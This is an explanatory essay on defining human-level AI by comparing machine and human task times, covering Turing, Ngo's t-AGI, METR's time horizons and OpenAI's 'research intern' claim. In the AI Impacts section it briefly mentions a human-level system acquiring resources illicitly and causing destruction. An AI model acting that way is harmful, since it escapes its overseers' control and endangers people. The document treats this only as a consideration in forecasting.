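# Defining human-level AI by comparing its time on intellectual tasks with human time

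## What a time-based definition of human-level AI says

Human-level AI is AI that meets a stated standard of human performance on a stated set of tasks. Researchers and forecasters often use the term interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they disagree on the standard. Some definitions base the standard on time. Under these definitions, a system is human-level if it can do complex intellectual tasks that take people a given time, such as a working day, or if it finishes such tasks within a given multiple of the time people need. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", for instance, compares a system with experts who have time t for each task.

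*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists proposed definitions that set very different standards. One requires a machine to be at least as intelligent as an average human. Under another, human-level AI would imply that machines could automate most of the tasks people do for pay, which is much more than any average human can do. A machine might meet the first standard but not the second, so two people who agreed on every fact about it could still disagree about whether it is human-level.

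A definition can sound practical without being measurable. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It could mean most job titles, most hours worked or most wages paid, and a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

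An operational definition specifies which tasks to set, whose work to compare, how to score it and what score is enough. In *What is AGI?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responds to the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss by arguing that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. This is a fair defence of research, but it doesn't help someone who has to settle a bet, draft a contract or announce that a system has crossed a threshold, because each of these requires a verdict.

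### Definitions without a clock

The best-known candidate is the test in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions.

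In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, whether or not employers actually use them for those jobs. He would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably, according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a table of definitions since 1947.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fuller wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) excludes aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. Respondents are meant to consider whether machines could do the tasks,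 not whether they would be adopted.

None of the three limits how long the work may take. The five minutes in Turing's forecast limit the questioning. HLMI covers quality and price, but a machine that took a month to do a translator's one-day job would satisfy the wording if its translation was better and cost less, unless the delivery date counts as part of the task.

A machine that answers quickly is at a disadvantage in the Turing test. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the answerer pauses for about thirty seconds before adding two five-digit numbers, and then gets the sum wrong. Turing recognised the problem. He wrote that a man posing as a machine would be given away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Jack Copeland, who introduces Turing's paper in *The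 Essential Turing* (2004), his edition of Turing's writings, concludes that Turing offered a criterion for thinking and not a definition of it. Success in the game is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks. A definition must also determine which machines don't think, and failure in the game shows little about that, because a thinking machine could fail merely by answering unlike a human.

One reason to include time in the definition is that a stupid procedure can solve a hard problem if it runs long enough. Copeland quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which the mathematician Max Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester computer analyse every variation of chess and find the best move, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Without a time limit, a computer running that routine would count as a perfect chess player. Newman said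 that solving a problem means solving it within a reasonable time, and Turing replied that the time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

Time also bears on an objection to the Turing test. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up its replies in a table of all possible conversations, though it would hardly be thinking. Copeland answers that nobody in the actual world could store so large a table and search it in a reasonable time. A time limit therefore excludes much brute force without requiring the judge to inspect how the machine works.

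"Reasonable" still needs a standard, and the time people take on the same task is the obvious one. Time also allows comparison across tasks such as writing a contract, a proof or a computer program, which can all be measured in hours but have no common scale of quality.

However, human time is a measure designed for humans. A pocket calculator does long division much faster than a person, but people infer little about its intelligence from that speed. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that designers of human tests assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence, so the results can mislead when a machine takes the test. Davis adds that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it.

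### Does a slow or expensive machine count?

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes two meanings of "human-level" that are often conflated. In the first sense, a system can reproduce what a human does, at any cost and any speed. In the second, it can replace a human, which means it costs no more than the human and people can use it in the same situations. A system that does everything a person can do, but costs ten billion dollars a year to run, is human-level only in the first sense.

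According to AI Impacts, the any-cost sense is relevant to how people will respond to the arrival of human-level AI, and to whether such a system would acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. One machine is enough for that, and its running costs hardly matter. The human-cost sense is relevant to the labour market, to very fast economic growth, and to the possibility that legitimate AI development accelerates into an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems). Cost matters in these cases because the machine has to compete with people, and an employer will not pay a thousand times the wage for the same work.

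The total cost of using a machine for a job is its hourly cost multiplied by the hours it takes. If a job takes a person eight hours at $50 an hour, the total is $400. A machine that costs $5,000 an hour and works ten times more slowly would take eighty hours and cost $400,000. Comparing only the hourly prices would put the machine a factor of 100 away from replacing the person, when the true factor is 1,000. AI Impacts concludes that an early system might be only a few orders of magnitude more expensive than a human per unit of time and yet much slower. It is therefore hard to infer how long it would take to get from an arbitrarily expensive human-level AI to one that could take a person's job, even if hardware prices keep falling.

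### Turing's ten-thousandth

A direct comparison of times is older than the Turing test. In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer that the National Physical Laboratory was designing. He said that, as a good working rule, the ACE could do any job a human computer could do "in one ten-thousandth of the time". A human computer was a person who calculated for a living, by fixed rules.

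Three terms make the remark exact. Human time is how long a person from a stated group takes to complete a task successfully. Machine time is how long the system takes on the same task, from instructions to finished result. The speed ratio is the first divided by the second:

speed ratio = human time ÷ machine time

The machine is faster when the speed ratio, human time divided by machine time, is above 1. Turing's rule amounts to a ratio of 10,000, so the ACE would take about 58 seconds to do a calculation that took a human computer 20 eight-hour days (576,000 seconds).

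Turing made an exception for jobs too trivial to be worth giving to the machine. His description of how the laboratory would handle a job suggests why. Staff would examine the problem, rough out a procedure, take standard instructions off the shelf, punch cards for any new ones and feed the cards into the machine. Suppose this took eight hours. If the clock starts when the customer brings in the problem, the twenty-day calculation takes the laboratory eight hours and one minute, and the speed ratio drops from 10,000 to about 20. For a calculation that a person could finish in an hour, the laboratory would be slower than the person, with a ratio of about one-eighth.

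Few people would call the ACE human-level because of that ratio of 10,000, which held only for calculation by fixed rules. Turing himself ranked speed below storage. He thought speed would make the machine commercially valuable, but that it would need a large memory to do anything beyond rather trivial operations.

Later writers who include speed in their definitions tend not to say what they are timing. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 described "powerful AI" as able to absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Neither phrase gives a speed ratio in the sense above. A system that acts fifty times as fast as a person but needs a hundred times as many actions to finish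 a task takes twice as long as the person.

### The general form

A time comparison, then, has to come with a statement of the tasks, the people and the standard. The following general form is a summary of the choices involved, not a quotation from any of the authors above:

> A system is human-level if, on at least a share p of the tasks in set D, it reaches the standard of people from group H with reliability at least q and speed ratio at least r.

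D is the collection of tasks and their weights. Nilsson's lecture slides on the employment test list receptionists, financial examiners, computer programmers and housekeeping cleaners; a definition restricted to intellectual tasks would exclude the cleaners. A badly chosen D undermines the whole definition. MIRI recounts that Allen Newell and his colleagues thought in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. "Plays chess as well as a grandmaster" is a testable criterion, but the machines that met it could do very little else.

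The share p determines how many tasks a system may fail and still count as human-level. With p = 0.9 and equal weights, it may fail one task in ten. With p = 1, even an unimportant failure would disqualify it. AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that cannot fully compete for the job of waiter only because a few customers prefer human waiters. "Human-level" would also be a strange name for the first machine to meet the p = 1 standard. Machines are much better at some skills than at others, so a machine that had only just matched people at every skill would be far better than them at many.

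H is the group of people the machine is compared with, and the choice of H affects both the standard and the human time. If a tax return takes a householder four hours and an accountant forty minutes, a machine that needs one hour has a speed ratio of 4 against the householder and about 0.67 against the accountant. The accountant's return is probably better too, which would raise the standard. Even with H fixed, the standard needs care. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces all hairdressers with haircuts that are very cheap but slightly worse in some respects. That AI fails by the hairdressers' standard, even if customers prefer its haircuts.

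Reliability, q, is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. At q = 0.8, the system must reach the standard in at least eight attempts out of ten. Some measurements include q but not r. For example, a time horizon is how long humans take on the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, and it does not measure how long the system takes.

The last letter, r, is the minimum speed the definition requires of the machine, as a multiple of human speed. If a task takes a person six hours, the machine has six hours to finish it at r = 1, sixty hours at r = 0.1, and twelve minutes at r = 30. Setting r to 0 removes the speed requirement, which gives the "any speed" half of AI Impacts' first sense. A definition that covers only whether a system can do day-long tasks also has r = 0, and time enters it through D, in the choice of tasks that take people a day. None of the letters represents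 money, so anyone concerned with the labour market must add a maximum price.

In an invented example, D contains five office tasks of equal weight, H is experienced office staff, and a tester has measured one system on all five.

| Task | Human time | Machine time | Speed ratio | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 60 min | 2 min | 30 | 95% |
| Answer a complaint | 30 min | 1 min | 30 | 90% |
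| Find the errors in a spreadsheet | 120 min | 6 min | 20 | 85% |
| Write and test a small program | 240 min | 8 min | 30 | 60% |
| Plan a two-day meeting | 480 min | 960 min | 0.5 | 90% |

Let p = 0.8, q = 0.8 and r = 1. The first three tasks qualify, but the program fails on reliability and the meeting fails on speed. The system therefore qualifies on 60 per cent of D and is not human-level. If r is lowered to 0.1, the meeting also qualifies, which raises the share to 80 per cent and makes the system human-level. Keeping r at 1 and lowering q to 0.5 gives the same result, because the program then qualifies instead of the meeting. With q at 0.8 and r at 30, only the contract and the complaint qualify.

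More testing would not show which of these verdicts is right, since they all rest on the same measurements. Whoever writes a definition has to choose a value for each of the five letters, and anyone else who uses it to judge a system has to find out which values its author meant.

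## Deciding which times to compare

Many definitions of human-level AI specify how long a person takes on a task but not how long the machine takes, so they can't be used to calculate a speed ratio. Other definitions compare the time each takes on the same task, or what each produces in the same number of hours. The same machine can pass under one of these comparisons and fail under another, so they need separate names.

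A human-limited comparison gives the person a fixed time and lets the machine run for as long as it takes. In a speed comparison, each side works until its result reaches a set standard, and the tester calculates the ratio of their speeds. An equal-time comparison gives both sides the same fixed amount of working time, and a judge scores what each has produced.

The table applies all three to a hypothetical machine and four office tasks. In the equal-time column, the time limit for each task is the time the person needs to finish it.

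| Task | Human time | Machine time | Human-limited | Speed ratio | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 10 min | 1 min | pass | 10 | pass |
| Mark a set of exam papers | 1 hour | 5 min | pass | 12 | pass |
| Write a market report | 8 hours | 16 hours | pass | 0.5 | fail |
| Plan an office move | 40 hours | never | fail | none | fail |

If only human time is limited, the machine passes three tasks, including the market report, which takes it sixteen hours. If the machine has the same time limit as the human, it passes two, because it can't finish the report in eight hours. Under a definition that requires passing 70 per cent of the tasks, the machine is therefore human-level only if its time is not limited.

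The speed comparison can't determine whether a machine is human-level until someone sets a minimum ratio. The person would finish the three tasks in 9 hours 10 minutes and the machine would need 16 hours 6 minutes, yet the average of the three ratios is 7.5, which makes the machine look much faster. The average also leaves out the office move, because a task that the machine never finishes has no ratio.

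If unfinished work gets no credit, passing at equal time in this table is the same as having a speed ratio of at least 1. The two comparisons can give different results when a judge can grade partial work. After eight hours, the machine's draft report might already be better than the person's finished one, so the machine would win at equal time even though it needed another eight hours to finish. The result also depends on how much time is allowed. With five minutes per task, the machine finishes the letter and the exam papers while the person finishes nothing, but with forty hours per task, the person finishes all four tasks and the machine finishes three.

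A "never" in the table is hard to establish because a tester can only observe that the machine had not finished when the test stopped. If the tester had stopped every run after twelve hours, the market report would also have been recorded as "never", and the machine would have passed only two tasks in the human-limited comparison. Anyone who tests a machine against a human-limited definition therefore has to choose a cutoff for the machine, even if the definition doesn't state one.

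### Ngo's t-AGI

The best-known human-limited definition comes from Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought a single threshold for AGI was becoming less useful as systems got closer to it, and he proposed a continuous scale instead. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. He illustrated the scale with examples:

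| t | Tasks on which the system would have to beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, justifying an opinion, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
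| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, running an experiment, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The last row depends on Ngo's view that people can almost always split longer projects into parts. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

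The definition and the examples don't quite match. In the definition, t limits the expert's time on any task. In the examples, t also selects the tasks, because each row lists things that experts can do in about that time. If t is one hour, the definition as worded includes the eight-hour market report, and the machine only has to beat whatever an expert can draft in an hour, which is a low bar. The examples suggest that the one-hour test would leave the report out. Anyone who borrows Ngo's definition should say which reading they mean.

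Ngo chose experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. He thought beating "most humans" at coding or chess was neither well defined nor very relevant. He doubted that the exact threshold for "expert" would make much difference. That may be true on his scale, where each step is 12 to 60 times longer than the last, but a speed ratio is more sensitive to the choice of people, as the tax return example showed.

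He arranges the scale by time because staying coherent over a long period is hard, for people as well as machines. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more calendar time, which leaves developers with less data. If this is right, a system's performance should fall as tasks get longer, and one number, t, would summarise much of what the system can do.

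Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that what a person does during a month matters more than the fact that it takes a month. He thought language models might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which is a month's work for a person. But he did not think they would ever do a month of original research on a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), because the researcher has to build up concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. He also expected passable summaries long before a summary as good as the one a typical expert could write in a month. In that reply, t also sets the quality the machine must reach, because an expert with more time can write a better summary.

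Ngo extended the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. This standard is higher because the system faces a group and must beat any such group, not just most experts. A (1 day, 10)-AGI and a (10 days, 1)-AGI both compete against ten days of labour, but the ten people have to divide the work and agree with each other, while the person working alone can build on what they learned the day before. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. As a commenter objected, nobody could arrange for 8 billion people to collaborate for a year, so this standard can't be used as a test, though it can still describe an idea of superintelligence.

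He also expected that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. For example, the first system to match experts on 100-minute tasks would be far better than any human at one-minute tasks.

### Does a machine that takes a century count?

Ngo's definition sets no limit on machine time, and he defended this when Byrnes questioned it. Byrnes pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many string theory questions in one second that were far beyond any AI. (Witten's answers draw on years of study, which raises the separate question of what experts may know in advance.) Ngo suggested that an AI could also pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought that one-second limit was cheating, because the AI had no time limit on Witten's questions. If GPT-4 couldn't answer one in five minutes, he wrote, it probably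 couldn't answer it in a thousand years. Ngo replied that this asymmetry was the whole point of his framework, which compares what AIs can do "in any amount of time" with what humans can do in a bounded amount of time.

Suppose a machine does everything on the one-hour list better than most experts, but takes a century for each task. A century is about 877,000 hours, so the machine's speed ratio is roughly one in 877,000, yet by Ngo's definition it is a 1-hour AGI. Max Newman's chess routine would count as a perfect player in the same way.

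Ngo wrote that he was setting aside how many copies of the system run and for how long. He thought a principled way to deal with this was probably to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. He expected that the hard part would usually be doing the task at all, and that a system able to do it would almost always need only a negligible fraction.

But this expectation is a forecast about machines, so it doesn't change which systems meet the definition. A limit on the fraction of the world's computing power wouldn't exclude the century machine either if it ran on one ordinary computer, because it would use a negligible fraction the whole time. One commenter proposed adding the system's power consumption in watts and its running time in hours to t and n. Including the hours would let the definition exclude the century machine. Someone replied that it didn't yet feel crucial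 to track the difference between a lot of computing for a short time and less computing for a long time.

Whether the gap matters depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to find out whether machines can do a kind of intellectual work at all, a slow success is enough. But many of the tasks on Ngo's list have deadlines. An accurate diagnosis is useless if it arrives a century after the patient's appointment, so a machine that takes that long has failed at the doctor's job. A human-limited definition can handle such tasks, but it must explicitly include the deadline as part of the task.

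Current AI systems are far faster than the century machine. METR is a research organisation that tests how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Much of this is because agents take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact machine times because they vary greatly with which company hosts the model and how the tester has set up the agent.

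That evidence supports Ngo's expectation, but the finding that successful agents are fast leaves out any very slow successes. METR stops its runs at a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process, and it counts an agent that would have succeeded later as a failure. METR reduces this problem by checking whether the text limit was high enough. The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the speed advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

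People often confuse human time with AI time when they read METR's headline measure, the time horizon. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the 50 per cent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This is a measure of how long tasks take humans, so it doesn't show that the model can work alone for nearly five hours. The model would probably finish a task that takes a human that long much sooner.

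Forecasts often leave the same ambiguity. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes one by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, who expected that by mid-2026 models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day. If the eight hours are machine time, a program that ran all day without making progress might qualify. If they are human time, an agent four times as fast as a person would need to work for only two hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is clearer in the same collection. He expects AI to do his small business's taxes "as well as a competent general manager could in a week", with 2028 as his median date. The week is the manager's time. The wording sets no limit on the AI's time, although Patel presumably wants the taxes filed by the deadline.

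### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Alongside his definition, Ngo published a list of things he was more than 50 per cent confident neural networks would do by the end of 2025. He described these predictions as mostly intuitions informed by the framework. He expected most of them to take about two years, but allowed 2.75 years because other people might judge the results by different standards.

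The prediction closest to a time-based definition was that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. It limits human time but sets no limit on machine time. The prediction failed, according to *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The market's creator settled it as "no" on 17 January 2026, using his own judgement. He had planned to invite counterexamples, and had agreed in advance that a small change to a company's own software would count as a task, even if it required knowledge of that software.

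The word "any" made this prediction much stronger than a claim about t-AGI, which concerns most tasks. One trader noted that models were then completing about half of a set of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes, but that this was an average, while the market depended on the worst case. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5 per cent when forecasters made their predictions to 72.6 per cent at the end of 2025. That is a clear majority of the tasks, but more than a quarter remained as possible counterexamples.

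Ngo's own estimate of the pace of progress didn't support the ten-minute prediction either. Asked when AI would act coherently over several days, he said, in what he called a very haphazard answer, that systems were at one second and that t might grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, t would grow from one second to a little over one minute in 2.75 years.

Ngo did better with his prediction that AI would outperform most peer reviewers. Reviewing a scientific paper is on his one-day list. In Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, traders put the chance at 73 per cent while the market was open. The plan was to ask Ngo for the verdict, and to settle the market at 50 per cent if he thought AI could either write reviews that people prefer or spot important errors, but not both.

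A later study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence than the betting. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On all three together, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human. METR had published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 by 19 December 2025, so at least one model that could match a paper's top-rated human reviewer was available before Ngo's deadline.

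The prediction looks right on this measure, but the measure may favour the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, and they made 4.2 on average, while human reviews contained 8.8. A reviewer who lists only the strongest points will tend to score better per point. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, and they showed 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans did not share, such as limited knowledge of a subfield's methods and losing track of material spread over many files. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21 per cent of their criticisms, against 3 per cent for pairs of humans. Even if individual AI reviews are better than those of most peer reviewers, that is therefore a poor reason to hand all reviewing over to AI. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers and not replace them.

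Ngo also predicted that AI would write publishable books of 50,000 words and award-winning short stories. One forecaster, in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025*, was surprised that AI could write a book with a mostly consistent plot as early as 2023. The evidence was a novella, supposedly more than 95 per cent written by ChatGPT, which *New Scientist* called "not awful". That falls short of Ngo's prediction. The same forecaster had expected a system that could pick up a randomly chosen video game and earn at least one achievement most of the time, and concluded that this still didn't seem fully possible in 2025. Ngo lists learning the rules of a new game as a one-hour task and becoming good at one as a one-day task. So a system that reviewed papers well could still fail at a task that takes people much less time, as Byrnes's objection would suggest.

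Ngo expected the best humans to still be ahead of AI at the end of 2025 in some things, including pursuing a plan robustly over several days, though they would be much slower. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 fits this, at least for software. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the top of its range, 20 hours 25 minutes, is less than three working days. Ngo also expected humans to stay ahead in proving new theorems, although AI would have proved at least one. *Hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster scores predictions for the following year, describes a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems. That news came after the end of 2025, so it doesn't show who was ahead then, but it suggests that any human lead would not last long.

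### OpenAI's "research intern"

A company can also use a human-limited definition to announce that it has reached a goal. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". This is its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher ...". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the September deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

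The few days are how long the tasks would take a person, and the definition sets no limit on how long the system may take. It also leaves open how often the system must succeed and how many such tasks it must manage, since "including" commits OpenAI only to some tasks of that length. Under this wording, a system that completed one task in ten after running for a week could count as a research intern.

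OpenAI published some of the missing information. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and the company grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also shorter than the few days in the definition. The definition allows human intervention because it specifies "under human direction". However, the human time measures how long a person takes to do a task alone, and an agent's success on a task of the same length may have included human help.

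The number of interventions doesn't show how much the researcher helped. Suppose a task would take a researcher eight hours. In one run, the agent finishes in two hours, including twenty minutes during which the researcher steers it. The speed ratio is 4, and the researcher saves 7 hours 40 minutes. In another run, the agent also works for two hours, but it stops halfway and waits while the researcher spends five hours tracking down its mistakes. The result arrives after seven hours, so the speed ratio is about 1.1, and the researcher saves only three hours. Both runs count as successes with one or more interventions. METR makes a similar point about its own figures, saying that finding out how much AI speeds up research requires measuring the time people spend prompting the system, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

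OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up across all the agents, many of which run at once, so the agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Converting it into human time requires knowing how fast the agents work and how much of their output is useful. If they were four times as fast as a researcher and all their output was useful, 24.8 hours of running would replace about 99 hours of human work. At the same speed, if only a tenth of the output was useful, it would replace about 10 hours.

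## Choosing the task set

The choice of tasks usually affects the verdict of a time-based definition more than any other choice. Chess is an extreme example. Epoch AI reports a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu of what machines' time horizons would be if measured on chess instead of software. Machines of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades. Yet those early chess machines could do very little else.

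Epoch AI points out that these figures are speculative. Chess ratings measure how well players do against each other, so Besiroglu had to assume how a rating translates into human time. That assumption can't be checked for the longest horizons, because nobody has measured how well people play when they can think for ten years.

The choice of game matters too. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), machines surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Someone who used chess as the test of general ability would have declared AI human-level about twenty years before someone who used Go.

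### The same machines in different domains

METR investigated whether the horizons it had measured on software tasks would hold on other tasks. It chose nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that had published scores for many models and for which it could estimate human times, and it ran almost no new experiments. It then estimated the task length at which each model's success rate would fall to 50 per cent. Some benchmarks had published only an overall score, which doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For those, METR assumed the same rate of decline as on its own software tasks.

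The human times came from very different sources, and some were rough:

| Domain | How METR estimated human time |
|---|---|
| Science questions | Average of the times two experts gave for each question |
| Contest mathematics | A METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| Competitive programming | A rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems |
| Visual computer use | Length of recorded demonstrations, increased to allow for human failures |
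| Self-driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds for cities and highways |

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model works from images of the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A system with a 100-minute horizon in software would have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in visual computer use. Under a definition that required a one-hour horizon, it would have passed on the software tasks and fallen far short on visual computer use.

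Much of this gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks. OSWorld, which introduced the visual benchmark, found them in more than 75 per cent of the failures it examined, even though the agents had often planned the right steps. Scores on the benchmark have since risen to about 80 per cent, so the 2025 gap doesn't describe current systems. But other gaps remain. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A definition restricted to intellectual tasks would exclude making coffee, but that restriction is also a choice about the task set.

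Other choices usually matter less than the choice of tasks. In the tax return example, replacing the householder with the accountant changed the human time by a factor of six. According to Epoch AI, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent shortened the horizon of the best system METR had measured by March 2025 by a factor of about four, from an hour to about 15 minutes. Only requiring near-perfect reliability has an effect comparable to the gap between software and computer use. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to a 99 per cent success rate gives a horizon of less than a minute.

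METR's comparison probably understates how much domains differ, because it covers mainly tasks that AI is relatively good at. METR notes that the benchmarks leave out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

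A time horizon only makes sense if a system succeeds less often as tasks get longer. If a machine succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks, whether they take a person five minutes or five days, its success rate doesn't fall to 50 per cent at any length. Similarly, if length has little to do with difficulty, people using a human-limited definition can't assume that a machine which can do day-long tasks can also do hour-long ones.

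METR's software tasks mostly meet this condition. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

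The link between human time and model success is much weaker in a broad sample of text-based work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each result without edits. The models succeeded 60 per cent of the time overall, and this fell only to about 53 per cent when tasks took people ten times as long. On METR's software tasks, where Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope four times as steep, the same increase in human time would lower the success rate from 60 to about 34 per cent.

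In half of the 22 job families, they found no statistically significant effect of task length. The models' success rate was lowest on legal tasks, at 49.8 per cent. It was 55.6 per cent on computing and mathematical tasks, even though those took people twice as long on average.

Mertens and colleagues think an important reason for the difference from METR may be that METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while theirs are often open-ended. Their format may also have helped the models with long tasks, because each prompt contained all the information required, and a worker who needs a week for a task may spend much of that week gathering it. METR's inclusion of very short, easy tasks doesn't explain the difference, since removing the shortest ones hardly changed METR's slope. Errors in the workers' estimates of human time are an unlikely explanation, since the estimates would have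 to be off by a typical factor of 5.5.

When the slope is this shallow, a small improvement in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. Suppose a new model succeeds on 55 per cent of tasks as long as the old model's 50 per cent horizon. Its own horizon would be about 1.5 times as long using the slope from METR's data, but about 5.5 times as long using the slope from the occupational tasks. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

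METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by less than 1.28. In the occupational data, doubling the task length multiplies these odds by only about 1.08 overall. By this standard, a time horizon would be the wrong measure for much of the work in the economy, and a definition would do better to state success rates on named tasks.

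Computer use falls in between. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Two of the leading models completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any longer than 163 minutes.

Tasks that are quick for people can still be hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1 per cent were easy for the agents and 44.4 per cent were hard. In one task, a pop-up window drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent works from occasional screenshots, so the window has moved by the time it clicks. These percentages come from at most 33 tasks, since about 70 per cent of the tasks in the benchmark take people more than an hour.

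Some substitutes for human time, such as video length, can be even worse predictors of whether a model succeeds. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To test whether irrelevant footage was hiding the relationship, METR ran a model on 3,000 questions and counted only the parts of each video needed for the answer. It still found little or no effect of length. Video length is also a poor guide to human time, because people can skip through a video.

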